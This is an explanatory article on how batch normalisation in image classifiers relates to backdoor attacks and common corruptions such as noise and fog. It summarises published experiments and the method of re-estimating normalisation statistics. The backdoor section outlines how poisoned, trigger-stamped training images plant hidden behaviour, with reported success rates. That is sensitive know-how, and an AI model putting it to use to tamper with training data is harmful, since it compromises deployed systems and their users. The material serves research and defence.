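# Batch normalisation and the vulnerability of neural networks to backdoors and common corruptions

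## What are batch normalisation, backdoors and common corruptions?

Batch normalisation (BN) is a layer in a neural network that rescales the signals passing through it to keep their average and spread steady. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it at Google, in *Batch Normalization*, to make training faster. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that almost all leading image-recognition models used it.

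Backdoors and common corruptions can both make an image classifier fail. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that makes a network output a class chosen by an attacker whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. A common corruption is a degradation of the image that no attacker designed, such as noise, blur, fog or compression.

Each batch normalisation (BN) layer rescales signals inside the network. It stores averages of the signals that the training images produced, and the network keeps using those averages after training. When later images have a common corruption such as fog, the stored averages no longer fit them. In a backdoor attack, the altered images that the attacker slipped into the training set also contribute to the averages.

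### What a BN layer computes

The image classifiers discussed here are mostly convolutional networks. Such a network turns an image into a stack of grids of numbers. Each grid, called a channel or feature map, measures how strongly one kind of pattern, such as an edge or a patch of colour, appears at each place in the image. During training, the network processes images in small groups called batches. After each batch, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce its error.

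BN treats every channel separately. It gathers all the values that the channel takes, across every image in the batch and every position in the grid. A batch of 32 images with a 10 × 10 grid gives m = 3,200 values. The layer then computes:

- the mean, μ = (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m
- the variance, σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₘ − μ)²) / m
- the normalised values, x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)
- the outputs, yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

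The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. The mean and variance are computed from the data, while the scale γ and the shift β, one pair per channel, are learned by gradient descent along with the ordinary weights. Ioffe and Szegedy added γ and β because normalising alone would restrict what the layer can represent. If γ equals the standard deviation and β equals the mean, the layer outputs its original input, so the network can undo the normalisation wherever that helps.

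If a channel has four values in the batch, 3, 9, 11 and 17, their mean is 10. The deviations are −7, −1, 1 and 7, whose squares add up to 100, so the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. Ignoring ε, the normalised values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If the network has learned γ = 2 and β = 1, the layer outputs −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

When Ioffe and Szegedy trained a network called Inception on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. A version with BN, a learning rate five times higher and a few other adjustments reached the same accuracy in 2.1 million steps. Ioffe and Szegedy credited the speedup to the steadier distribution of each layer's inputs, but researchers still dispute this explanation.

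### Training mode and test mode

In training, a BN layer uses batch statistics, which are the mean and variance of the current batch, so the network's response to an image depends on the other images in the batch. The value 17 came out as 3.8 above, but in a batch with the values 17, 27 and 27 it comes out as −1, because the mean is 22 and the standard deviation is still 5. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this variation helped their networks generalise to new images. They wanted the output at test time to depend on the input alone, though, because otherwise a traffic sign's predicted class could change with the other images in the batch.

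So the layer switches to recorded statistics, a mean and variance stored during training. Ioffe and Szegedy computed them at the end, by averaging over many training batches. Software usually keeps a running average instead. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*, the implementation in a widely used programming library, the update after each training batch is

new recorded value = (1 − momentum) × old recorded value + momentum × batch value

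with a default momentum of 0.1. If the recorded mean stood at 8 and the batch mean is 10, the new recorded mean is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. The variance follows the same rule, except that PyTorch divides by m − 1 rather than m before storing it, which hardly matters when m runs to thousands. Older batches fade quickly under this rule. At the default setting, about nine-tenths of the recorded value comes from the last 22 batches, so the recorded statistics describe the end of training far more than its beginning.

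Once the statistics are fixed, the layer's output is a linear function of its input. With a recorded mean of 10, a variance of 25 and the same γ and β as before, the output is y = 0.4x − 3, whatever else is in the batch.

The disadvantage is that the layer's calculation stays the same when the inputs shift. Suppose fog raises every value in the channel by 5. The layer still subtracts 10, so every output is 2 too high. Schneider and colleagues point out that the signals then no longer have zero mean and unit variance, which all the later layers depend on. However, the recorded statistics are just stored numbers, so anyone who has the network can change them after training without changing any learned weights.

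### How a backdoor gets into a network

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with little effort. They observed that many users send their training out to a cloud provider or download a finished network, so they never see how it was trained. Their simplest experiment used MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, labelled them with the output they wanted the trigger to produce, and added them to the training set. Then they trained the network, sometimes after adjusting settings such as the batch size.

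The method works because the labels are false. When a picture of a 7 is labelled 8, the shape of the digit doesn't account for the label, but the bright patch does. The examples that the network currently gets wrong also have the most influence on gradient descent, so the mislabelled copies cause large changes to the weights until the network has learned the patch.

Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single pixel. The backdoored network's error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and it gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered digits. A variant that moved every digit up by one succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images. A poisoning rate of only 10% was enough, where the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. In a later experiment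 on road signs, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Two details of these experiments are relevant to BN. The digit network had no BN layers, so a backdoor does not need them, though this doesn't show whether they make one easier to plant. In the road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Researchers call a channel a "backdoor neuron" if removing it sharply weakens the backdoor.

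Two numbers describe a backdoored network. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary images, with neither trigger nor corruption. A competent attacker keeps it high, because the victim will check it. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only test images that do not belong to the target class to begin with:

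ASR = Pr( network outputs the target class on the triggered image, given that the true class is not the target )

It helps to check for this exclusion when comparing papers, because it changes the score. With ten equally common classes, a perfect network with no backdoor would score 10% if the target class were included and 0% if it were excluded.

Later attacks mostly change the trigger, to make it harder to see, or leave the labels alone, so that someone inspecting the training set finds nothing odd. These are the ones that recur in the research on BN:

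- **Blended** mixes a pattern into the picture instead of pasting a patch over it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed only about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 to pass 90% ASR on a face recogniser with pattern triggers, without knowing anything about the network.
- **SIG** adds a faint ramp or wave of brightness to images of the target class only, with their labels unchanged. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, saw it weaken rapidly on MNIST when they altered less than 20% of the target class.
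- **Clean-label**, the attack by Turner and colleagues, also keeps every label correct, but first makes the poisoned images hard to recognise, so that the network has a reason to rely on the trigger.
- **Refool**, from *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), uses a trigger that looks like a reflection in glass.
- **WaNet** bends the whole picture slightly. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, reached 99.55% ASR and 94.15% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes.
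- **Input-aware** is an earlier attack by the same two researchers, in which the trigger varies with the image.

Barni and colleagues report poisoning rates as a share of the target class, so poisoning 20% of one digit affects only about 2% of MNIST. The attacks also assume different levels of access. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker adds a few images to someone else's data, whereas in Nguyen and Tran's, the attacker controls the whole training run and supplies the finished network, including its recorded statistics and weights.

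### How researchers measure corruption

The standard tests come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C takes the validation images of ImageNet and degrades them in 15 ways:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
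- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent test built on CIFAR-10. Networks must be trained without these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how they handle unexpected inputs.

Some corruptions hide an object far more than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich do not simply average the errors. They divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012. For a corruption c, let E₁ to E₅ be the network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ AlexNet's. The corruption error is

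CE(c) = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a common later network, scores 76.7. Its CE is 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur, so on the blur it has barely improved on AlexNet. In plainer terms, it classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and, by Schneider and colleagues' count, 39.2% of corrupted ones.

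A network may have a lower mCE only because it classifies images better in general, whether or not they are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing and so measures how much accuracy the network loses to corruption. By that measure, the networks from AlexNet to ResNet had not become more robust, and if anything had become less so. The distinction matters for BN, which can lower mCE by improving accuracy on clean images without reducing the accuracy lost to corruption.

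### Corruptions, triggers and adversarial perturbations

Backdoors and common corruptions are easy to confuse with adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes, usually from the network itself, to make the network misclassify the image. The attacker searches for a weakness that already exists in a network whose training nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in an honestly trained network.

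A corruption may look much like an adversarial perturbation, but it isn't tailored to the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a network's average accuracy over the corruptions it is likely to meet, and adversarial robustness as its accuracy under the most damaging change within a small size limit.

A trigger works because the network learns to respond to it during training, so the attacker can choose almost any pattern. In the road-sign experiment, a network without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly and 82.0% of signs with the yellow square. A backdoored network, trained to give a random wrong answer when the square was present, classified 1.3% of signs with the square correctly. The square was therefore a mild corruption for the network without a backdoor, but nearly all of the damage to the backdoored network's accuracy came from its training.

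The same kind of distortion can be a common corruption or a backdoor trigger. Stretching an image is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and a gentle warp is the trigger in WaNet. Nguyen and Tran trained their network to react to one particular warp and ignore others, and its accuracy on randomly warped CIFAR-10 images was 93.55%, almost the same as on clean images. Backdoors also overlap with adversarial perturbations, which one version of the clean-label attack uses to make its poisoned training images hard to learn.

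BN raises three questions. The first is whether normalising by batch during training leaves a network more open to backdoors, or more fragile under noise and fog. The second is what the recorded statistics reveal about the data, including any trigger hidden in it. The third is what happens when someone changes those statistics in a finished network. Ioffe and Szegedy raised this last possibility, suggesting that a network might adapt to new kinds of data "with just a recomputation of the population means and variances". An answer to one question does not settle the others. If changing the statistics removed a backdoor, for instance, it would not follow that BN had helped the attacker to plant it.

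## Do networks with batch normalisation cope worse with common corruptions?

Networks with BN usually classify noisy images less accurately than similar networks without it, at least when the images are small. On blur, weather and most other common corruptions, the difference is small and sometimes favours BN. Most direct comparisons date from 2019 to 2022 and use networks that were standard at the time, mainly VGG (a plain stack of convolutional layers) and ResNet (which adds shortcuts that carry signals past groups of layers).

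### Comparisons with and without BN

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks with and without BN and tested both on corrupted images. They mostly used VGG, because it was developed independently of BN, and removed BN without replacing it. They also tested a WideResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, in which they replaced BN with Fixup, a way of choosing the initial weights so that a deep network can train with little or no normalisation. The Fixup network still had one BN layer, just before the classification layer, so that comparison is between many BN layers and one.

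The first test added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation half that of the dataset's pixel values. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, BN raised the clean accuracy of an eight-layer VGG from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered its accuracy on noisy images from 83.6% to 78.1%. On CIFAR-10, BN lowered accuracy on noisy images from 79% to 73% for the eight-layer VGG and from 69% to 58% for the WideResNet.

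They then used the noise corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, averaging over the five severities. Each cell gives the accuracy without BN (or, for the WideResNet, with Fixup), followed by the accuracy with BN:

| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Impulse | Shot | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers | 87.9 → 88.7 | 65.6 → 56.4 | 58.8 → 51.2 | 71.0 → 65.4 | 70.8 → 66.3 |
| VGG, 13 layers | 91.7 → 93.0 | 64.5 → 43.6 | 63.3 → 49.7 | 70.9 → 56.8 | 71.5 → 60.4 |
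| WideResNet | 94.6 → 95.9 | 63.3 → 51.2 | 66.7 → 56.0 | 71.7 → 63.0 | 73.5 → 66.6 |

BN made every network worse on every kind of noise, at every severity. The effect was much smaller when averaged over all 19 corruptions (the standard 15 and four extras). BN raised the mean error by 1.9 percentage points for the eight-layer VGG, 2.0 for the 13-layer VGG and 1.6 for the WideResNet. These figures use plain error rates, without the usual division by AlexNet's errors.

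Nearly all of that increase comes from noise. For the other 15 corruptions, the same figures imply that BN made the 13-layer VGG about 1.4 points more accurate and the WideResNet about half a point, with no clear difference for the eight-layer VGG. BN's effect on a single corruption could also reverse from one network to another. With reduced contrast, BN lowered the eight-layer VGG's accuracy by 4.4 points but raised the WideResNet's by 4.9.

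On ImageNet, the noise penalty mostly disappeared. Galloway and colleagues took four VGG networks of different depths from a public library, each with and without BN, and counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. Under noise, BN made one of the four slightly worse and the other three better, by up to 4.7 points. The library didn't publish the training settings, so this comparison is weaker than the ones on CIFAR-10, but it's a good reason not to assume that the noise penalty holds for every dataset.

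### Clean accuracy, learning rate and regularisation

BN changes several other things about training that might affect robustness, most obviously clean accuracy. The networks with BN were more accurate on clean images, so their losses under noise can't be due to their being worse classifiers in general. But their higher clean accuracy may explain their gains on other corruptions. With BN, the 13-layer VGG gained about 1.4 points on the non-noise corruptions and 1.3 points on clean images, so those corruptions reduced its accuracy by about as much as they did without BN.

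BN also allows a higher learning rate, which means larger changes to the weights at each step. Galloway and colleagues trained both versions of the eight-layer VGG at the same rate. For the 13-layer network they used 0.1 with BN and 0.01 without, so the largest gap in the table, 20.9 points on Gaussian noise, reflects both BN and a tenfold difference in learning rate. The eight-layer gap of 9.2 points is more reliable. They also retrained the eight-layer network with BN at the higher rate, and it still did worse on their own noise test, with 77% against 81.7%.

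The third difference is regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Ioffe and Szegedy suggested that networks with BN need less of it. If people then turn down weight decay, which penalises large weights, that reduction might be what makes the networks fragile. Galloway and colleagues checked this by training a small network with and without BN on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. Without weight decay, BN lowered accuracy under noise from 93.8% to 79.3%. With the same weight decay in both versions, BN still lowered accuracy, but by less than half as much, from 95.9% to 90.2%.

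### Does BN discard information?

Galloway and colleagues proposed that BN loses information that the network needs. It gives every channel the same mean and variance before the learned scale and shift, so any information in those two quantities is lost. Swapping one image in a training batch also changes the network's representation of all the others, and each further BN layer amplifies the change. Galloway and colleagues illustrated this with points on two concentric circles, one per class. In a deep network with BN and random initial weights, the two classes had mixed together by the 14th layer, but they stayed apart without BN.

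This argument does not explain the results well. A trained BN layer is a fixed linear function, so two images that produce different values in a channel before the layer still do after it. The illustration also comes from an untrained network, whereas trained networks with BN separate the classes of clean images slightly better than networks without it. A general loss of information should do damage under every corruption, but the damage occurs mostly under noise.

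If variation between batches caused the harm, larger batches should reduce it, because their statistics are steadier. In Galloway and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, robustness instead fell as the batches grew. However, they raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so the fall may not be due to batch size.

### Useful but fragile features

Galloway and colleagues also made the more modest suggestion that BN may make networks rely more on fine texture, which fits their results better. Noise wipes out fine texture but leaves shapes and edges visible, so a network that relies on texture will suffer most from noise.

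Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, developed a similar idea. They treat a network as a collection of features, each of which turns an image x into a number f(x). With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define:

- a useful feature: the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so the feature tends to agree with the label
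- a robust feature: the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed small change to each image
- a non-robust feature: it is useful, but the worst small changes destroy the agreement

They argue that BN shifts a network towards non-robust features. In their most direct test, they built training images in which the robust and non-robust features indicated different classes. With BN, the network first learned the robust features, reaching about 80% accuracy on them within a few passes through the data. It then forgot most of them and came to rely on the non-robust ones. Without BN, it relied on the robust features throughout. When they trained on images whose only useful features were non-robust, the network without BN never did better than chance.

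They also wanted a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on accuracy. Their measure, local input gradient similarity (LIGS), starts from the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the image, which is the direction in which changing the pixels raises the network's error fastest. They compute it for an image x and again after adding slight noise ν, then take the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

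LIGS = average of cos( ∇ℓ(x, y), ∇ℓ(x + ν, y) )

A value of 1 means that the direction hasn't changed. Networks with BN had lower LIGS throughout ordinary training. Width, depth, learning rate, weight decay and optimiser had much smaller effects, so it is less likely that one of these explains the difference.

LIGS is only indirect evidence about corruptions, though. By default, Benz and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, far fainter than the noise in the corruption tests. LIGS measures how smoothly the loss changes very close to a clean image, where adversarial perturbations operate, but a corruption such as thick fog takes a photograph much further from the original.

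In a separate test, Benz and colleagues compared a 16-layer VGG with and without batch normalisation on corrupted images. The version without it did better on noise but worse on fog and reduced contrast. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial images, also improves results on noise and worsens them on fog and reduced contrast. Benz and colleagues infer that noise mainly damages non-robust features and that fog and reduced contrast mainly damage robust ones. If so, "non-robust" is a misleading name outside the adversarial setting, because a network that relies on these features copes better with fog.

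Asgari Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues (2022), in *Counterbalancing Teacher*, offer a mathematical reason why normalisation might have this effect. They consider a linear model with more weights than training examples, so that many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent then tends to find the smallest weights that fit. Without normalisation, it minimises

θ₁² + θ₂² + …

where θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the weights. If each feature is first divided by its standard deviation s, it minimises

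s₁²θ₁² + s₂²θ₂² + …

A large weight on a feature that varies little now costs less, so the model relies more on such features.

An example with two training images shows how normalisation can make a model more sensitive to noise. Suppose the first feature is 2 in one image and −2 in the other, the second feature is 1 and −1, and the correct outputs are 1 and −1. Without normalisation, the smallest weights that fit are 0.4 and 0.2. With normalisation, both features become 1 and −1 and receive equal weights, equivalent to 0.25 and 0.5 on the original features. Equal noise in both features produces output noise with a variance proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.20 without normalisation and 0.31 with it. But a disturbance to the first feature alone affects the normalised model less, because that feature's weight has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25.

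This would explain why a network might do worse on noise but about as well, or better, on other corruptions. However, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens in each layer of a deep network, and in the linear model the difference disappears with enough training examples.

In an experiment on MNIST, researchers added a red and a blue square to every 3 and trained networks to tell 3s from 2s. When they removed the squares at test time, accuracy collapsed in networks with batch normalisation (BN) but not in those without it. The squares resemble a backdoor trigger added to correctly labelled images, except that every image of a 3 had them. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, networks without normalisation also had lower error than networks with BN or two alternatives to it, though the normalised networks did better on clean images.

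Their results for PointNet, a network that classifies 3D shapes from sets of points, are more mixed. Removing BN raised accuracy on noisy shapes from 74.7% to 78.7% and on sparse ones from 60.5% to 72.6%. But it lowered accuracy on shapes with missing parts from 81.5% to 76.8% and on partly hidden shapes from 39.5% to 35.1%. The average over all the test sets, including the clean one, rose by only half a percentage point.

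### Comparisons with other normalisers

Several alternatives to BN compute the mean and variance from one image at a time. Instance normalisation uses each channel separately, layer normalisation uses all the channels together, and group normalisation uses groups of channels. These methods need no recorded statistics because they recompute them for every image, including corrupted ones.

Schneider and colleagues compared BN with group normalisation and Fixup on ImageNet-C. The figures are mCE, so lower is better:

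| Network | BN | Group normalisation | Fixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 67.6 |

BN did worst at every depth, though the differences were small for ResNet-101. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found a larger gap on CIFAR-10-C. Their ResNet-50 classified 74.0% of the corrupted images correctly with BN, 82.4% with group normalisation and 83.2% with instance normalisation. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was again higher with group normalisation than with BN (43.6% against 40.2%), but with instance normalisation it was only 34.4%.

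These gaps could come from what the networks learned or from recorded statistics that no longer fit the images. The second explanation has strong support. When Schneider and colleagues replaced the recorded statistics with ones computed on corrupted images, the networks with BN overtook both alternatives at every depth. In the CIFAR-10-C comparison, the same change brought the ResNet-50 with BN to 83.1%, level with instance normalisation. The comparison is a little unfair because the networks with BN could use a whole batch of corrupted images, while the others had to process each image alone. Still, the gap is hard to attribute mainly to fragile features if new statistics can close it without changing the learned weights.

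### Adversarial perturbations

The evidence against BN is more consistent for adversarial perturbations. Galloway and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image's pixels in many small steps to increase the network's error. For the eight-layer VGG on CIFAR-10, BN lowered accuracy under one version of the attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. It also lowered the top-five accuracy of all four ImageNet networks by 8.5 to 11 points, including the three that it had helped under noise.

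Benz and colleagues found the same with instance, layer and group normalisation. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classified 28.0% of the attacked images correctly without normalisation, 19.5% with batch normalisation, and between 13.7% and 20.3% with the other three methods.

Adversarial results are a poor guide to corruptions, however. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, group normalisation was less accurate than BN under attack (6.4% against 9.2%) but more than eight points better on CIFAR-10-C. Recomputing the statistics also affects the two kinds of damage differently. Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to recorded statistics that don't fit adversarial inputs. But in the 2020 corruption study, recomputing the statistics on adversarial images reduced accuracy under attack further.

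Networks that have learned fragile features can sometimes still be made more robust. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took such networks and adversarially trained only the BN layers. This produced moderate robustness to attack on CIFAR-10, but training only the BN layers from scratch, on top of random features, did not.

### Training without a normaliser

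Removing BN to gain robustness usually made early networks less accurate on clean images, but later designs narrowed the gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, used a ResNet that standardises each layer's weights instead of the signals passing through it. They trained it on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, which is difficult for BN because the two kinds of image have different means and variances and a BN layer stores only one set of statistics.

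On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 reached 74.1% clean accuracy and 22.5% under PGD. The same kind of training with BN gave 59.3% and 13.6%.

For common corruptions, Wang and colleagues added two more kinds of altered training image. One came from DeepAugment, which passes images through an image-processing network with randomly changed weights, and the other from a set of changes meant to reduce reliance on texture. A network with BN trained on the same mixture did worse in most tests than networks with BN trained on one kind of altered image. The smaller normaliser-free network, a ResNet-26, did best on ImageNet-C, on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and on sketches. The normaliser-free ResNet-50 also did best on renditions and sketches, but on ImageNet-C it was 3.1 points behind a network with BN trained with DeepAugment alone.

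This is good evidence that BN works badly with a mixture of very different training images. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because Wang and colleagues did not take a normaliser-free network trained only on clean images and test it on ImageNet-C. A network without BN also can't use the methods that adapt a trained network to corrupted images by re-estimating BN's recorded statistics.

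## How does re-estimating the statistics on corrupted images recover accuracy?

Re-estimation replaces a BN layer's recorded statistics with ones computed on corrupted images, or blends the two, without changing any learned weights. It needs no labels, because computing a channel's mean and variance doesn't require knowing what the images show. On ImageNet-C, it raises the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by about ten percentage points.

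### Why the recorded statistics stop fitting

The channel from the earlier example has values of 3, 9, 11 and 17 on clean images, a recorded mean of 10 and a recorded standard deviation of 5. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the layer outputs −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. If fog halves the differences between the values and raises their overall level, giving 11.5, 14.5, 15.5 and 18.5, the layer outputs 1.6, 2.8, 3.2 and 4.4 with the recorded statistics. In most of these networks the next step sets negative values to zero, so the first value, which would be set to zero on clean images, stays at 1.6 in fog.

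The foggy values have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2.5. If the layer uses those numbers instead, it outputs −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8, exactly as on clean images. The same thing happens whenever a corruption multiplies a channel's values by some positive number a and adds some number b. The mean becomes aμ + b, the standard deviation becomes aσ, and

((ax + b) − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

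so a and b cancel out. Real corruptions are messier than this. Noise, for example, adds a different random amount at every pixel, which no single a and b can undo. Re-estimation corrects the level and spread of each channel, but not the rest of the damage.

Schneider and colleagues proposed that much of the difference between clean and corrupted images does take this simple form. To test the idea, they measured how far each corruption moves the statistics, using a quantity called the normalised Wasserstein distance. For one channel with recorded mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, and corrupted values μₜ and σₜ, its square is

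W² = (μₜ − μₛ)² / σₛ² + (σₜ / σₛ − 1)²

The fog example gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Averaged over the layers of a ResNet-50, the distance rose almost in a straight line with the error rate within each family of corruptions. Predictions from a line fitted to one extra corruption per family missed the error on the others by an average of about 6 percentage points for noise, 7 for digital corruptions and 11 for blur and weather.

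Benz and colleagues, in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, describe the statistics as recording an image's style rather than its content. They found that, at a randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50, batches of different clean photographs had nearly the same means and variances, but adding noise changed both noticeably. Because the statistics depend much more on the noise than on what the photographs show, a few unlabelled images are enough to re-estimate them. Some backdoor defences rely on a similar correction for images that carry a trigger.

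### Blending recorded and new statistics

Researchers who adapt networks to new kinds of data were already using re-estimation, under the name AdaBN. Schneider and colleagues applied it to ImageNet-C in these steps:

1. They took a trained network and kept all its learned weights fixed, including each BN layer's scale and shift.
2. They divided the test images that had the same corruption and severity into batches of n images.
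3. They passed a batch through the network and, at each BN layer in turn, computed every channel's mean μₜ and variance σₜ² on that batch.
4. They blended these with the recorded mean μₛ and variance σₛ².
5. The layer normalised the batch with the blended values and passed the result on, and at the end the network classified the images as usual.

The blending formula is

blended mean = N/(N + n) × μₛ + n/(N + n) × μₜ

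blended variance = N/(N + n) × σₛ² + n/(N + n) × σₜ²

N is a pseudo-count that weights the recorded statistics as if they had come from N images, against the n real ones. Setting N to 0 uses only the new statistics, and a very large N leaves the recorded ones almost unchanged.

With N = 16 and n = 8, the recorded statistics get a weight of 16/24, or two thirds, and the new ones get one third. In the fog example, the blended mean is 11.67 and the blended variance is 18.75. The layer then outputs about 0.9, 2.3, 2.8 and 4.2, values that are only part of the way back to the clean outputs.

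The reason to accept a partial correction is that a few images give unreliable statistics. Let μₜ and σₜ² now stand for the true values over all images with the corruption. If a batch supplies n independent values, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

( N²(μₜ − μₛ)² + nσₜ² ) / (N + n)²

The first term, the error from keeping the old mean, grows with N, while the second, the error from the small sample, shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best N as σₜ² / (μₜ − μₛ)², so the further a corruption moves the mean, the less weight the old mean should get. Schneider and colleagues derive bounds that include the same two terms and another for the standard deviation.

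Their measurements show the same trade-off. These are mCE figures for a ResNet-50, which scores 76.7 without adaptation:

| Images per batch (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 64 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 61.7 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

With a single image, the network does worse than AlexNet at N = 1, but at N = 16 it improves on the unadapted network. By 64 images, the choice of N hardly matters. Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. They tuned N on labelled images from four extra corruptions, although the adaptation itself uses no labels.

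### How much accuracy comes back

Schneider and colleagues also tested networks that others had trained to resist corruption. Some of these were trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image. The strongest was a ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet. "Full" adaptation here means computing the statistics on all 50,000 images for the plain ResNet-50 and on 4,096 for the others.

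| Network | mCE, unadapted | mCE, 8 images | mCE, full | Accuracy, unadapted → full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 | 39.2% → 50.7% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 48.3% → 59.8% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 | 58.1% → 64.5% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 40.7 | 38.0 | 65.2% → 70.3% |

All 25 standard networks from a public library also improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE. The gain disappears in some conditions, such as when a batch mixes many different corruptions.

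In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, full adaptation restores 11.5 of the 36.9 percentage points of accuracy that the plain ResNet-50 loses on corrupted images. That is less than a third, so their conclusion that changes in the means and variances can mostly explain the loss seems too strong. Their distance measure also still tracked the error rate after adaptation, so the corruptions that move the statistics furthest probably do other damage too. They are more convincing when they argue that many of the features a network relies on must survive in the corrupted images, since new statistics alone restore some accuracy.

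Benz and colleagues independently reached similar results with a simpler procedure. For each corruption and severity, they picked 32 images at random, computed the statistics once, and replaced the recorded ones entirely. The network could then classify new images one at a time. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7% for a ResNet-50, and from 58.1% to 63.3% for the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. In a test on noisy CIFAR-10 images, as few as two images helped, and using more than 32 added little.

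They also found large gains in adversarially trained networks. One such ResNet-50 classified only 31.1% of ImageNet-C images correctly, well below an ordinary ResNet-50, but reached 46.9% with statistics re-estimated on the corrupted images. Much of its apparent weakness therefore came from using statistics that did not match those images.

Correcting only the mean or only the variance gave very different results on the two datasets:

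| Statistics replaced | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.2% | 39.2% |
| Mean only | 69.3% | 37.2% |
| Variance only | 79.3% | 34.2% |
| Both | 73.0% | 48.7% |

On CIFAR-10-C, correcting only the variance worked better than correcting both the mean and the variance, but on ImageNet-C, correcting either one alone was worse than correcting neither. Benz and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is a good reason not to apply detailed conclusions from small images to large ones.

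The position of the corrected layers also mattered. On CIFAR-10-C, replacing the statistics in only the first third of a ResNet-50 gave 83.7% accuracy, slightly more than replacing all of them. Replacing only those in the last third gave 74.5%, compared with 74.0% with none replaced. This makes sense if the early layers pass their errors on, and correcting the statistics in the last third can do little to undo them.

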